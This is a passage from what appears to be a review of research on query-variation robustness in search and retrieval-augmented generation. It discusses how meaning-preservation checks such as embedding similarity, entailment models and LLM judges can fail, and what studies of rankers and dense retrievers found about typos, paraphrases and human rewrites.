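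The team wanted variants whose wording had low overlap with the original query but whose meaning annotators rated as highly similar. Both measures are needed because an exact copy has perfect similarity and an unrelated query has almost no overlap.

High overlap does not show that a variant kept its meaning. For example, adding "not" before "safe" in the invented seed "foods safe to eat during pregnancy" reverses the request but leaves an overlap of 6/7, or 0.86. The faithful paraphrase "what can pregnant women safely eat" has an overlap of only 0.20.

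### Checks based on embeddings

Reading every pair becomes impossible at scale. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, generated 264,761 paraphrases of multiple-choice questions and checked their meaning only indirectly. They showed that language models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases of a question increased, and that average accuracy was the same, 0.54, on the first and fifth (last) paraphrases. Neither result rules out changed meanings, because paraphrases that ask something else would also produce more distinct answers, and accuracy would also match if the first and fifth paraphrases changed the meaning equally often. The team left manual checks to future work.

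A common automatic check converts both texts into vectors, called embeddings, and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The variant passes if the similarity is above a threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check of this kind that a working system used to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed in meaning. The check missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", yet the similarity was 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.60.

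Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the harmful edits scored between 0.83 and almost 1.00, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even the best thresholds, chosen using the correct answers, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.57 on one set of texts and 0.55 on the other, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Frias attributes the failure to word overlap. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In his data, the reversals averaged a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatements averaged 0.06. A measure that responds mainly to wording will therefore score the reversal as more similar to the original. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a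 similarity of 0.96, and negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that short texts such as "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" can also score as highly similar.

Part of the problem is that similarity is usually defined mainly by topic and leaves out negation, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out. Two queries about food in pregnancy share a topic even if their meanings differ. In the audit, changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" becoming "should") were even harder to detect than negation. Obligations rarely matter in a search query, but quantities often do, for example in a search for the side effects of a 50 mg dose.

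Some embedding models do better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two strongest of nine configurations scored the paraphrase higher 79 to 90% of the time. But each part of the comparison had only ten pairs, one person labeled them, and the texts were short instructions rather than queries. The miss rate of 56 out of 56 may not carry over to search, although the bias toward shared words probably does.

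A similarity limit can also appear in the prompt, where it ensures even less. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5-mini to make a query harder to read while keeping its embedding similarity above 0.7. The model can't compute that number as it writes, so the limit is only a request to stay close to the original, and someone still has to measure the similarity afterward.

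### Checks based on entailment

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. The check has to run in both directions, because a narrower statement usually implies a broader one but not the reverse. "She bought a Maryland fishing license" implies "She bought a fishing license", so a one-way test could accept a variant that drops the state's name. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) required a score of at least 0.75 in each direction.

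The evidence for entailment models is mixed. In Frias's audit, one such model ranked faithful rewrites above harmful ones 83% of the time on the first set of texts, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, on a set written separately. The second set was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 71%.

Search queries are also an awkward input for these models, which developers usually train on pairs of full statements. It's unclear what follows from "maryland fishing license" because it doesn't state anything. A good result on complete questions may not hold for keywords.

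### A language model as judge

The most flexible check is to ask a language model whether the two texts mean the same thing. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini judged, yes or no, whether a paraphrase kept the meaning without adding or removing constraints. The pipeline first discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then applied this check and the entailment check. GPT-4.1-mini had also written the paraphrases, so it might miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

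Five annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. If the annotators saw only paraphrases that the pipeline had kept, as the description suggests, 2% to 7.6% of the kept paraphrases were bad. The figures don't show how many good paraphrases the pipeline threw away.

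*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports the same numbers of pairs for three of the benchmarks and the same agreement rates for two, so this is presumably the same annotation, not independent confirmation. It does specify that the percentages measure people's agreement with the pipeline, not with each other.

Adding a second judge, and keeping a paraphrase only if both judges approved it, raised the agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7% but left fewer paraphrases. The average number per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini.

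A very strict judge can reject almost everything. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), one setting was right about 92% of the time when it accepted a pair, but it accepted only 6.5% of the truly equivalent pairs. It wrongly accepted 2 pairs and missed 316, so it must have accepted about 24 in total, which is very little data for the 92% figure. The paper defends this trade-off for training data, where losing good pairs only shrinks the dataset. The loss matters more in a robustness test because the few surviving pairs are unlikely to be typical.

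A judge's pass rate needs the same caution. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o found five failures among 2,400 altered prompts, a preservation rate of about 99.8%. On a sample that three people also rated, GPT-4o's grade on a five-point scale matched the raters' rounded average 83% of the time. Most mismatches may be harmless differences of one point, but a judge this imprecise can't establish a failure rate as low as 0.2%.

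*AgentRobustBench* (2026) used only a model to check its typos and paraphrases, with samples of about 50 pairs for each kind of change. Even if a perfect judge found no failures in 50 pairs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

Planting known errors is a better way to find out what a judge misses. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) does this with three automatic edits: adding a negation, swapping "and" with "or", and replacing a name or date with another of the same type. A researcher could make the same edits to a few hundred seed queries and count how many of the edited queries the judge accepts. *Brittlebench* planted plausible but faulty paraphrases among the items its human annotators rated, which serves the same purpose as Alaofi and colleagues' trap questions.

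The instructions to a judge should also cover rewrites that narrow the request, since these are easy to accept. *WeFair* (2026), a study of query rewriting for short-video search, gives the example of "crepe cake", where adding "how to make" changes the task and adding a dairy-free restriction creates a requirement the searcher never had. The paper counts "eating videos" as a correct addition because that user's recent searches support it. In a robustness test, even that rewrite should fail, because the relevance judgments belong to the original query and there is no search history to justify the extra words. Human annotators for *Hallucination-R1* (2026) were told, in an instruction that would also suit a model, to fail a paraphrase if it introduces, drops or alters an important name, relation or condition, or shifts the intent that determines the answer.

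### Spelling and grammar checkers

Spelling and grammar checkers can test whether a variant contains the requested error, but not whether it keeps its meaning. Jang and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a grammar checker, on queries that GPT-5-mini had made ungrammatical, and regenerated any query in which it found no mistake. Alaofi and colleagues checked GPT-4's misspellings with Bing's spell checker, and its reorderings by comparing alphabetical lists of the words. The pass rates of 80% and 69% therefore measure how well GPT-4 followed instructions. The team did not ask annotators whether these two kinds of variant kept their meaning.

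A variant can pass a test that compares sorted word lists and still have a different meaning. "Flights from london to paris" and "flights from paris to london" contain the same words, so their sorted lists match. A typo can also form another word, such as "dishing". A test that requires a misspelling would reject that variant, but a test that only checks for leftover nonsense words would accept it.

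It therefore helps to have people read a sample of each kind of variant. In Jang and colleagues' study, two co-authors read 100 variants, and one passed 96% of them and the other 98%. That is only about 17 variants for each of the six kinds of change, too few to notice if one kind fails 10% of the time.

Queries written by people need checking too. Jang and colleagues had 12 volunteers reword questions, and showed them the correct answer to keep the meaning from changing. One original question was which of two films has the director who was born earlier. The volunteer's version begins "Who was born first", so the answer becomes the director instead of the film. A system that replied with only the director's name would answer the new question correctly but probably be marked wrong.

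### How bad variants distort the result

Suppose a share $p$ of the variants are invalid. If the average loss is $d_v$ on valid variants and $d_i$ on invalid ones, the test will measure

$$\text{measured drop}=(1-p)\,d_v+p\,d_i$$

The loss on invalid variants is usually larger because the system searches for the changed meaning, while the relevance judgments still apply to the original query. If a quarter of the variants are invalid ($p=0.25$), and the loss is $d_v=0.04$ on valid variants and $d_i=0.30$ on invalid ones, the measured drop is $0.75\times0.04+0.25\times0.30=0.105$. This is more than two and a half times the true loss from rewording, and the invalid variants account for 71% of the measured drop. Even if only 7.6% of the variants were invalid, the highest rate that Faghih and colleagues' figures suggest, the measured drop would be 0.06 instead of 0.04.

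Invalid variants can also make a good system look worse than a poor one. When "popular food in switzerland" becomes "popular food in zurich", a system that responds to the change will return pages about Zurich and lose points, while one that doesn't will lose little. Suppose two systems each lose 0.04 on valid variants, but one loses 0.30 on invalid variants and the other loses 0.10. At $p=0.25$, their measured drops are 0.105 and 0.055, so the second system looks about twice as robust because it responds less to changes in the query's meaning.

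Replacing each invalid variant with the seed query causes the opposite error, an underestimate. The replacements show no drop, so the measured drop becomes $(1-p)\,d_v$, which is 0.03 in the example when the true drop is 0.04. Exact copies of the seed left in the test set also lower the measured drop.

Penha and colleagues replaced invalid variants with the original queries in their main results, and they note that the losses are therefore lower bounds for generators with few valid variants. The effect is large for WordNet synonyms on TREC-DL-2019, where only 16 of the 43 variants were valid. Averaged over all 43 queries, BM25's nDCG@10 fell by 0.13 with synonyms and by 0.20 with swapped letters. The 27 replaced queries contributed no loss, so the 16 valid synonym variants must have lost an average of $0.13\times43/16$, or about 0.35. All 43 swapped-letter variants were valid, so their average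 loss stays at 0.20, which is less than the loss from valid synonym variants.

Leaving out the invalid variants avoids both errors, as long as the experimenter compares the remaining variants with the seed scores of the same queries. Here that leaves 16 queries, which may be unusual because a crude synonym tool could paraphrase them.

### What a strict filter removes

A filter that rejects every change of meaning would remove 43% of the differences that Penha and colleagues found between people's queries in UQV100. The table breaks these differences down by kind, based on 550 labeled pairs. Some pairs have more than one label, so the percentages are shares of differences, not of pairs.

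| Difference between two people's queries | Share | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| different words for the same thing | 33% | yes |
| one query broader or narrower | 26% | no |
| keywords against natural language | 18% | yes |
| another aspect of the topic | 17% | no |
| word order | 6% | yes |

In one pair with a broader and a narrower query, a worker typed "american civil war" and another asked for the number of battles in South Carolina during that war. The exact shares are uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately on 25 pairs that all three labeled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But most of their disagreements concerned the first and third rows, which both cover variants that keep the meaning, so the 43% may be more reliable than the kappa indicates.

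Filters can also reject human paraphrases that preserve meaning. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) reports average scores above 0.88 on a standard similarity measure for machine paraphrases of documents, on all but one dataset. It cites an average of 0.78 for human paraphrases. The two averages come from different texts, so the gap is only suggestive, but a threshold of 0.80 would reject the average human paraphrase while keeping the typical machine one.

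Filtering also removes more good paraphrases for some searchers than for others. *Say It Another Way* (2025) compared automatic filtering rules with human judgments and found that the rules most often rejected good paraphrases when the rewrite used African American English or switched between active and passive voice. They most often accepted bad paraphrases when the rewrite replaced words with synonyms or used formal language. A test set built with such rules would contain too much formal language and too little dialect, even if the generator had produced both in the right proportions.

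Comparing each variant with the backstory instead of the seed would preserve more of the variety in human queries. "Signs of spider bite" is a reasonable query for someone worried about spiders in the garden, even though it doesn't paraphrase a question about which spiders bite. But the relevance judgments would then have to cover everything the backstory might lead a person to ask, and a lower score on one query could mean that its part of the need is harder to serve, not that the system handles the wording badly.

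## Experiments that change the query and measure the loss

Once a variant has passed its checks, a researcher can compare its score with that of its seed query. Only the wording has changed, so the average difference in score over enough queries is the effect of the wording. Nearly all of these experiments find that scores fall, but the most harmful types of change differ between experiments. The ranking of changes by harm also seems to have shifted as retrievers have improved.

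### Seven rankers and four kinds of change

Later studies copy the 2022 experiment by Penha and colleagues, who ran their query variants through seven rankers. BM25 and RM3 match words, and RM3 also adds terms from the first results to the query. KNRM and CKNRM are small neural re-rankers, while EPIC, BERT and T5 are re-rankers built on large pretrained language models. Each re-ranker reordered BM25's top 100 documents.

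On valid variants, the rankers lost an average of 20.6% of their nDCG@10 on TREC-DL-2019 and 19.2% on ANTIQUE. In points, the average losses were:

| Change | TREC-DL-2019 | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|
| typo | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| paraphrase | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| to keywords | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| word order | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The drop was statistically significant in 103 of the 140 combinations of generator, ranker and test set, and no combination showed a significant gain. Reordering the query's words can't affect BM25, and it hardly affected the language models. T5, for example, fell only from 0.700 to 0.697 on TREC-DL-2019.

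The gap between typos and paraphrases may be smaller than the table suggests. Averaging the published scores for the four paraphrasers gives a loss of about 0.10 on TREC-DL-2019, not 0.08. The team says those scores also include seed queries that replaced the invalid paraphrases. If so, BERT lost about 0.22 per valid paraphrase, compared with 0.27 per valid typo.

In a two-step system, a bad query can hurt both retrieval and re-ranking. When the query had a typo, BM25's top 100 results contained on average only 25% of the relevant documents, and its top 1,000 contained 48%. Penha and colleagues gave BERT longer lists to re-rank, but effectiveness still dropped. They then ran BM25 with the seed query and gave the variant only to the re-ranker. The average loss fell from 20% to 9%, so about half of it came from the retrieval step. Unjudged documents do not seem to explain the drop in effectiveness,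 because the share of judged documents in the top ten rose slightly.

Some rewrites improved BERT's score. It rose by 0.47 when back-translation turned "what is sosiology" into "what is sociology", and by 0.34 when deleting the stopwords turned "who is robert gray" into "robert gray". The typo in the sociology example was in the benchmark's own query, and back-translation corrected it.

Always using the best-scoring wording, whether seed or variant, would have raised the average by 0.08 on TREC-DL-2019 and 0.06 on ANTIQUE. But choosing this way requires knowing the scores, and when the highest of up to eleven scores beats the seed's, luck is usually part of the reason. Merging the rankings from all the variants into one doesn't require knowing the scores, but it did 3% worse than the seed query alone on TREC-DL-2019 and 10% worse on ANTIQUE.

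Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models* and added newer models, including dense retrievers built on much larger language models. These had the same weaknesses, but to a lesser extent. To reduce the losses, the team tried rewording the instruction that one such retriever, E5, receives with each query, but this gave no significant improvement over the developers' own instruction. They also tried training on the query variants. Training on all four kinds made two models more robust to every kind on ANTIQUE, but significant losses remained. Training on only one kind could make a model worse at handling the others.

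### Dense retrievers built on language models

The largest recent experiment on dense retrievers reverses part of the 2022 order. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested eight retrievers. Six use language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and two, Contriever and BGE-M3, are older and much smaller. They applied five changes based on Penha and colleagues' categories (a typo, a reordering, a synonym, a paraphrase and the removal of stopwords) to the queries in four datasets, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

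On MS MARCO, whose web search queries average six words, a single typo lowered Contriever's nDCG@10 by about 42% and BGE-M3's by about 17%. Three general-purpose retrievers built on language models, Qwen3, Linq and GTE, lost only 6 to 12%. But DIVER and ReasonEmbed, trained for queries that need reasoning, lost about 27%, so building a retriever on a large language model does not guarantee resistance to typos.

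Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the eight models' scores by 22 to 27% on the same dataset, and paraphrasing lowered them by 13 to 20%. A synonym therefore lowered the scores of the three most typo-resistant models much more than a typo did.

Bad synonyms may cause part of that damage. The team used the same two synonym tools as Penha and colleagues, whose annotators had rejected between a third and two thirds of the tools' output, and it doesn't mention filtering out invalid variants. In its own example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" becomes "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". A reader can still guess the meaning, but a 25% loss on such queries doesn't measure the loss from good synonyms. This problem affects the typo results less because a wrong letter seldom changes the query's meaning. Comparing models is also safer than comparing kinds of change, because every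 model received the same flawed variants.

Query length explains some of the differences between datasets. Paraphrasing lowered performance by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where the questions average 17.6 words, and by an intermediate amount on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that average 9.2 words. A longer query has other words to make up for a poor replacement. When stopwords were removed, BGE-M3 lost about 20% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA, but no model lost more than 10% on MS MARCO, where the queries are already close to keywords.

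Li and colleagues also looked for properties that predict robustness. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss from typos on Natural Questions fell from 17.4% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 10.1% for the largest (8 billion), though size helped less with paraphrases and reordering. Across seven retrievers, the loss from typos rose with the average cosine similarity between random pairs of document vectors, with a correlation of 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.91 on MS MARCO. A plausible explanation is that when document vectors all point in similar directions, a small shift in the query's vector may change which documents are nearest.

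The team then tested whether crowding causes the fragility. It retrained the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty for similar document vectors, which cut the average similarity on FiQA, a set of financial questions, from 0.80 to 0.14. Retrieval quality stayed the same, but robustness did not consistently improve. The correlation between crowding and fragility may still help someone choose among existing models.

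### Where the loss arises in RAG

Perçin and colleagues tested four retrievers and three language models, first alone and then in all twelve combinations, to separate the effect of wording on retrieval from its effect on the language model. They scored retrieval by Recall@5, the share of a question's relevant documents that appear in the first five results. The table shows Recall@5, in percent, for the dense retriever BGE and for BM25 on Natural Questions (NQ) and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

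| Query | BGE, NQ | BM25, NQ | BGE, BioASQ | BM25, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 64.6 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| more formal | 61.7 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| redundant | 55.1 | 23.6 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| ambiguous | 51.6 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| typos, 10% of words | 50.0 | 25.9 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| typos, 25% of words | 34.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 | 29.9 |

A more formal tone did the least harm in every column. Adding redundant remarks hurt BM25 most on BioASQ, where it led BGE by 9 points on the original questions and trailed it by 8 on the padded versions. The losses from ambiguity are harder to interpret because the model was prompted to write questions that were unclear to answer.

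The paper concludes that lexical retrievers withstand typos better than dense ones, but this depends on the dataset and on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage. On Natural Questions with the lighter typos, BM25 lost fewer points than BGE (10.0 versus 14.6) but a larger share of its score (28% versus 23%). On BioASQ, BM25 lost more by both measures, possibly because a misspelled drug or gene name leaves it with little else to match.

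The team tested the language models alone in two settings. In the closed-book setting, the model answered from memory. In the oracle setting, it received only relevant documents, as if retrieval had been perfect. Typos greatly reduced accuracy in the closed-book setting, but most of the loss disappeared in the oracle setting, especially with the lighter typos. A model that can't interpret a misspelled name may recognize it when the correct spelling appears in the documents.

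Redundant remarks sometimes improved the closed-book answers of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The added text may have helped the model recall related facts, although GPT-4o was instructed not to insert anything that would answer the question directly. On BioASQ, redundant remarks sharply reduced the models' accuracy in both settings.

In the combined systems, the main source of the loss depended on the dataset and how the questions were changed. Using BGE and Llama, Perçin and colleagues correlated each question's change in final accuracy with its change in retrieval and its change in the oracle setting. For the heavier typos on Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.40 with retrieval and 0.03 with the oracle setting, which suggests that the loss arose in retrieval. For redundant questions on BioASQ, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.35, so a test of the retriever alone would have missed most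 of the loss.

### Questions reworded by people

According to Jang and colleagues, earlier tests of complete RAG systems, including Cao and colleagues' *Out of Style* and the QE-RAG benchmark (both 2025), left out queries written by people. Jang and colleagues included both human-written and generated queries in their own experiment. They used adaptive RAG, in which the system decides when to search and what to search for, so rewording a query can also change those decisions.

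They took 500 questions from each of six question-answering datasets and made six variants of every question. The table shows the start of each variant for "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri (1996 Film)?"

| Variant | Beginning |
|---|---|
| casual | "Yo, quick one — who's the kid of the director" |
| hard to read | "By whom is the progeny of the director" |
| statement | "I want to know who is the child" |
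| command | "Name the child of the director" |
| spelling errors | "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme" |
| grammar errors | "Who are the childs of the director" |

The nlpaug library added the spelling errors, and GPT-5-mini wrote the other variants. The spelling example has five misspelled words, which makes it a much harsher test than a single typo. The hard-to-read version is meant to reflect how users write in less structured settings, but GPT-5-mini was prompted to use academic synonyms, passive voice and embedded clauses, so few people would type the result.

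Twelve volunteers then reworded 100 questions from each dataset. Each question received two human versions, which makes 1,200 in all.

The team tested two ways of controlling retrieval. DRAGIN searches when the language model's probabilities and attention weights suggest it is unsure, while Search-o1 has the model write search queries as it reasons. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Search-o1, averaged over three runs, with QwQ-32B as the language model and BM25 as the retriever.

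| Dataset | Original | Human rewrite | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 38.2 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 41.2 | 59.6 |
| TriviaQA | 77.6 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MuSiQue | 33.8 | 27.0 | 24.0 |

Human rewrites did more harm than spelling errors on the first three datasets, where one document can answer each question. Spelling errors did more harm on the other three, where each question requires facts from several documents.

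The improvement from spelling errors on Natural Questions is probably not real. The original score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and the hard-to-read questions scored even higher, at 67.8. For Llama on the same dataset, the paper reports a similarity of exactly 1.000 between the answers to the original questions and those to four kinds of variant. This is hard to believe because the model's output was partly random, and it suggests a data-processing error.

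With Contriever in place of BM25, human rewrites appear to do much more damage. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same system answered 59.2% of the original questions correctly, 45.8% of those with spelling errors and 43.4% of the human rewrites. The other five kinds of variant lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. These results may not mean that an ordinary rewording by a person does as much damage as several misspelled words, or that prompted paraphrases reveal almost none of that damage.

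However, the human and generated conditions probably do not cover the same questions. Only 100 of the 500 questions have human rewrites. The paper's charts of human rewrites use a matched subset of questions that have them, but the table with the Contriever results doesn't mention a subset. Of the 56 scores for original and generated questions in that table, 55 are multiples of 0.2%, as one run on 500 questions would produce. One run on 100 questions would give whole percentages. The 59.2% is therefore almost certainly the score for all 500 questions.

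If those 100 were a random sample, the system's accuracy on their original wording could easily be between 51 and 68%. The loss from human rewrites would then be between 7 and 24 points, not exactly 15.8. So there was very likely a loss, and the matched charts also show lower accuracy for human rewrites on most datasets. But the 2.4-point gap between human rewrites and spelling errors is too small to show which did more harm. With BM25, human rewrites lowered the same system's accuracy by only 4.7 points.

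Rewording also changed when the systems searched. Depending on the dataset and method, up to 55% of questions had at least one human rewrite that changed whether QwQ retrieved. On SQuAD, the rate was about 45% both at the usual temperature and at temperature 0, so randomness in the model's word choice is not the main cause. The average number of searches per question does not show this instability because it hardly changed. In the Contriever test on 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was 4.93 for original questions and 4.96 for human rewrites.

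### What the rewriters saw

The volunteers reworded existing questions instead of starting from an information need of their own. Jang and colleagues showed them the original question and its answer, asked them to imagine putting the question to a system like ChatGPT, and told them to make more than minor changes. Someone who has just read a question will probably reuse some of its words, although that last instruction discourages copying. The team therefore describes the results as controlled reformulations, not as what a user would type first. All twelve volunteers were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers with experience in language processing or a related field, and they often used AI tools.

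The instructions also gave people more freedom than the model had. The guidelines for people allowed "information loss, addition, or simplification" as long as the same answer still fit, whereas the prompt for statements and commands told GPT-5-mini not to add details or change the intent. The experiment therefore compares the effects of different instructions as well as different writers. The paper cites the human versions' embedding similarity to the originals as evidence that they kept their meaning, but this measure can miss a changed request.

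In the paper's main example of how a system's searches drift after a rewording, a volunteer changed the question from which film has the older director to one about a person. The system began both runs by looking up the two directors in almost the same words, but the searches then diverged. By the fourth search, the volunteer's version had led to "harvest 3000 years korean movie director", although *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is an Ethiopian film. The fourth search for the original question was for the birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo, an Italian director who made neither film, yet the paper counts it as a success because it returned at least one useful document. The example is weak evidence that the human wording caused the drift, because the original run also went wrong and the rewording changed the question's meaning.

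Nobody has reported how many of the 1,200 rewrites have this problem. The mistake is easy to make in questions that compare two films by their directors, because a writer shortening the question may drop the word "film". An independent reader could check the 200 rewrites for 2WikiMultiHopQA in an afternoon. Rescoring the valid ones against the same 100 original questions would give a much better estimate of the loss from human rewrites.

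### Are human queries harder because they are less predictable?

Jang and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. The human rewrites were shorter than the other versions and had a higher token-level loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. (This "loss" has nothing to do with a loss of search quality.) For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

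where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the token-level loss is 3.0, and if every token has a probability of 1 in 50, it is 3.9. Perplexity, which Perçin and colleagues used, is the same measure on another scale: $e$ raised to the power of the token-level loss, or 20 and 50 in these examples.

Perçin and colleagues found that their prompted variants were more predictable than the original questions, while Jang and colleagues found that human rewrites were less predictable. Together, these findings may suggest that language models write queries that are easy for other language models, so prompted test sets underestimate the difficulty of human wording.

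The evidence for this is mixed. Jang and colleagues' hard-to-read variants also came from a prompted model, and they too were less predictable than the originals, so predictability depends on what the prompt asks for. Those variants did little damage to the system in the table above, which scored 63.9% on them with BM25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 62.2% on the originals. The ambiguous questions in the other study were more predictable than the originals, yet BGE's recall on Natural Questions fell by 13 points when it was given them. More predictable queries are therefore not always easier for a retriever.

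Formatting and length also affect the comparison. Many of the original questions in Natural Questions are in lower case with no question mark, while GPT-4o wrote polished sentences, which are easier to predict for a language model trained mostly on edited text. The human rewrites, by contrast, are short, which can raise their average token-level loss even if their wording is ordinary. The first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict because the model has little context, and a short query has few later tokens to bring the average down.

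Jang and colleagues describe a chain in which unpredictable, compressed wording makes the system's search queries drift, so it misses documents and answers wrongly. The first step matters most, but the correlations within the human rewrites support it only weakly. For Search-o1, the similarity of the system's search queries to the original ones had a rank correlation of only −0.15 with token-level loss and 0.29 with query length. Similarity was much more strongly correlated with whether the system found different documents (−0.75), but that is almost true by definition, since different searches usually return different documents. These results fit the explanation that short rewrites omit useful cues somewhat better than the explanation that unpredictability itself does the harm.

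### From the loss per edit to the loss in use

These experiments measure the loss from each change, but the average loss in use also depends on how often each change occurs. If a share $f_k$ of queries has change $k$, and that change costs $L_k$ on average, then

$$\text{average loss}=\sum_k f_kL_k$$

Suppose system A loses 0.20 points of nDCG@10 on typos and 0.02 on paraphrases, while system B loses 0.10 and 0.08. B has the smaller average loss on a test set that is half typos and half paraphrases, but A has the smaller average loss if only 10% of the variants are typos.

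| Share of typos | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.110 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.090 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038 | 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.082 |

The two systems tie when typos make up 37.5% of the variants. Both systems are the same in every row of the table, and the measurements are correct. The winner depends on how many variants of each kind researchers generate, and they usually choose those numbers for convenience.

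Weighting losses by how often people make each kind of change also alters the headline result from 2022. Penha and colleagues used ten query generators, three of which make typos. If each generator counts equally, the average losses on TREC-DL-2019 combine to about 0.12. In UQV100, which has corrected spelling, 58% of the meaning-preserving differences between people's queries were changes of words, 32% were changes between keywords and natural language, and 10% were changes of word order. Weighting the losses in those proportions halves the combined loss to about 0.06. If another 10% of the variants had typos, it would be 0.08.

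Those proportions are only illustrative, because they come from pairs of queries that crowd workers wrote for imagined needs. Estimating the loss in actual use requires error rates from real searches. Li and colleagues recommend reporting each kind of change and each dataset separately, which lets readers apply their own weights. For example, a team whose search engine has a spell checker could give typos a low weight and count only those the checker misses.

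Even with correct frequencies, most of these experiments would not fully represent real queries, because they apply one change at a time and real queries often combine several. The losses from separate changes can't simply be added to get the combined loss. If a typo has already made BM25 miss every relevant document, a bad synonym in the same query can do no further harm. In another query, either change alone may be harmless because the word it leaves intact still identifies the right page, but the two together may make the search miss it. The 1,200 human rewrites do combine changes of length, grammar and vocabulary, so they can't show how much of the loss each change caused.

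## Generated variants compared with crowd-written queries

A controlled change to a query doesn't show whether the result looks like something a person would type, so researchers give people and language models the same backstories and compare the queries they write. The outcome depends a good deal on what researchers compare, since a model's queries can match people's in length but not in wording, and can still retrieve the same pages when the wording differs.

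### Real-looking text and matching results

Kruff and colleagues review ways to compare generated queries with real ones. Some tests are based on the text, and range from simple counts, such as the number of words, to asking people to tell real search sessions from simulated ones. Others involve running both sets of queries and comparing the scores, how several systems rank by those scores, or the retrieved documents.

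*Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) describes a blinded comparison of generated and human-written queries for finding scientific papers. Its generator, MAPLE-Synth, uses human-written queries as examples. Judges compared 150 MAPLE-Synth queries with queries from other sources, and most comparisons with human-written queries ended in a tie. Queries that a model wrote with no human help did much worse. They contained more constraints than people's queries, and their wording was too specific and too formal.

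A tie means that a single query looks plausible, but it is weak evidence that a whole set reflects how people search. If a model wrote only full questions for the fishing license backstory, judges might accept every one, even though many people would type a few keywords instead.

Studies that compare results often report several effectiveness scores, such as nDCG, precision and recall, but these scores are not independent evidence. Kruff and colleagues analyzed four datasets of real and generated queries, three of which have the relevance judgments needed to compute the scores. On those three, the average correlation between the scores was 0.77. All of the scores depend on where the relevant documents appear in the same ranking, so a query that does well on one usually does well on the others. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated measures,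 also grouped them together.

Measures of wording formed a separate group, but their average correlation with one another was only 0.47, so word overlap and embedding similarity are less interchangeable than precision and recall. Measures of overlap between the retrieved documents sometimes formed their own group and sometimes joined the wording measures, with which their average correlation was 0.41. The analysis compared one generated query with one real query at a time, but choosing other queries at random changed the correlations by at most about 0.15. Kruff and colleagues recommend that validation studies combine measures of different kinds rather than add another effectiveness score.

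### Rank-biased overlap

Two queries can have the same nDCG@10 and no result in common, for instance if each returns a different pair of good pages about fishing licenses. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber and colleagues introduced in 2010, compares the two lists of results directly. At each depth $d$, it takes the share of the first $d$ results that the lists have in common. It then averages these shares, with weights that shrink as $d$ grows:

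$$\mathrm{RBO}(S,T,p)=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|S_{1:d}\cap T_{1:d}|}{d}$$

Here $S_{1:d}$ and $T_{1:d}$ are the first $d$ documents of each list. $p$ sets how fast the weights shrink and can be read as the chance that a person who has looked at one result goes on to the next. The score is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no documents.

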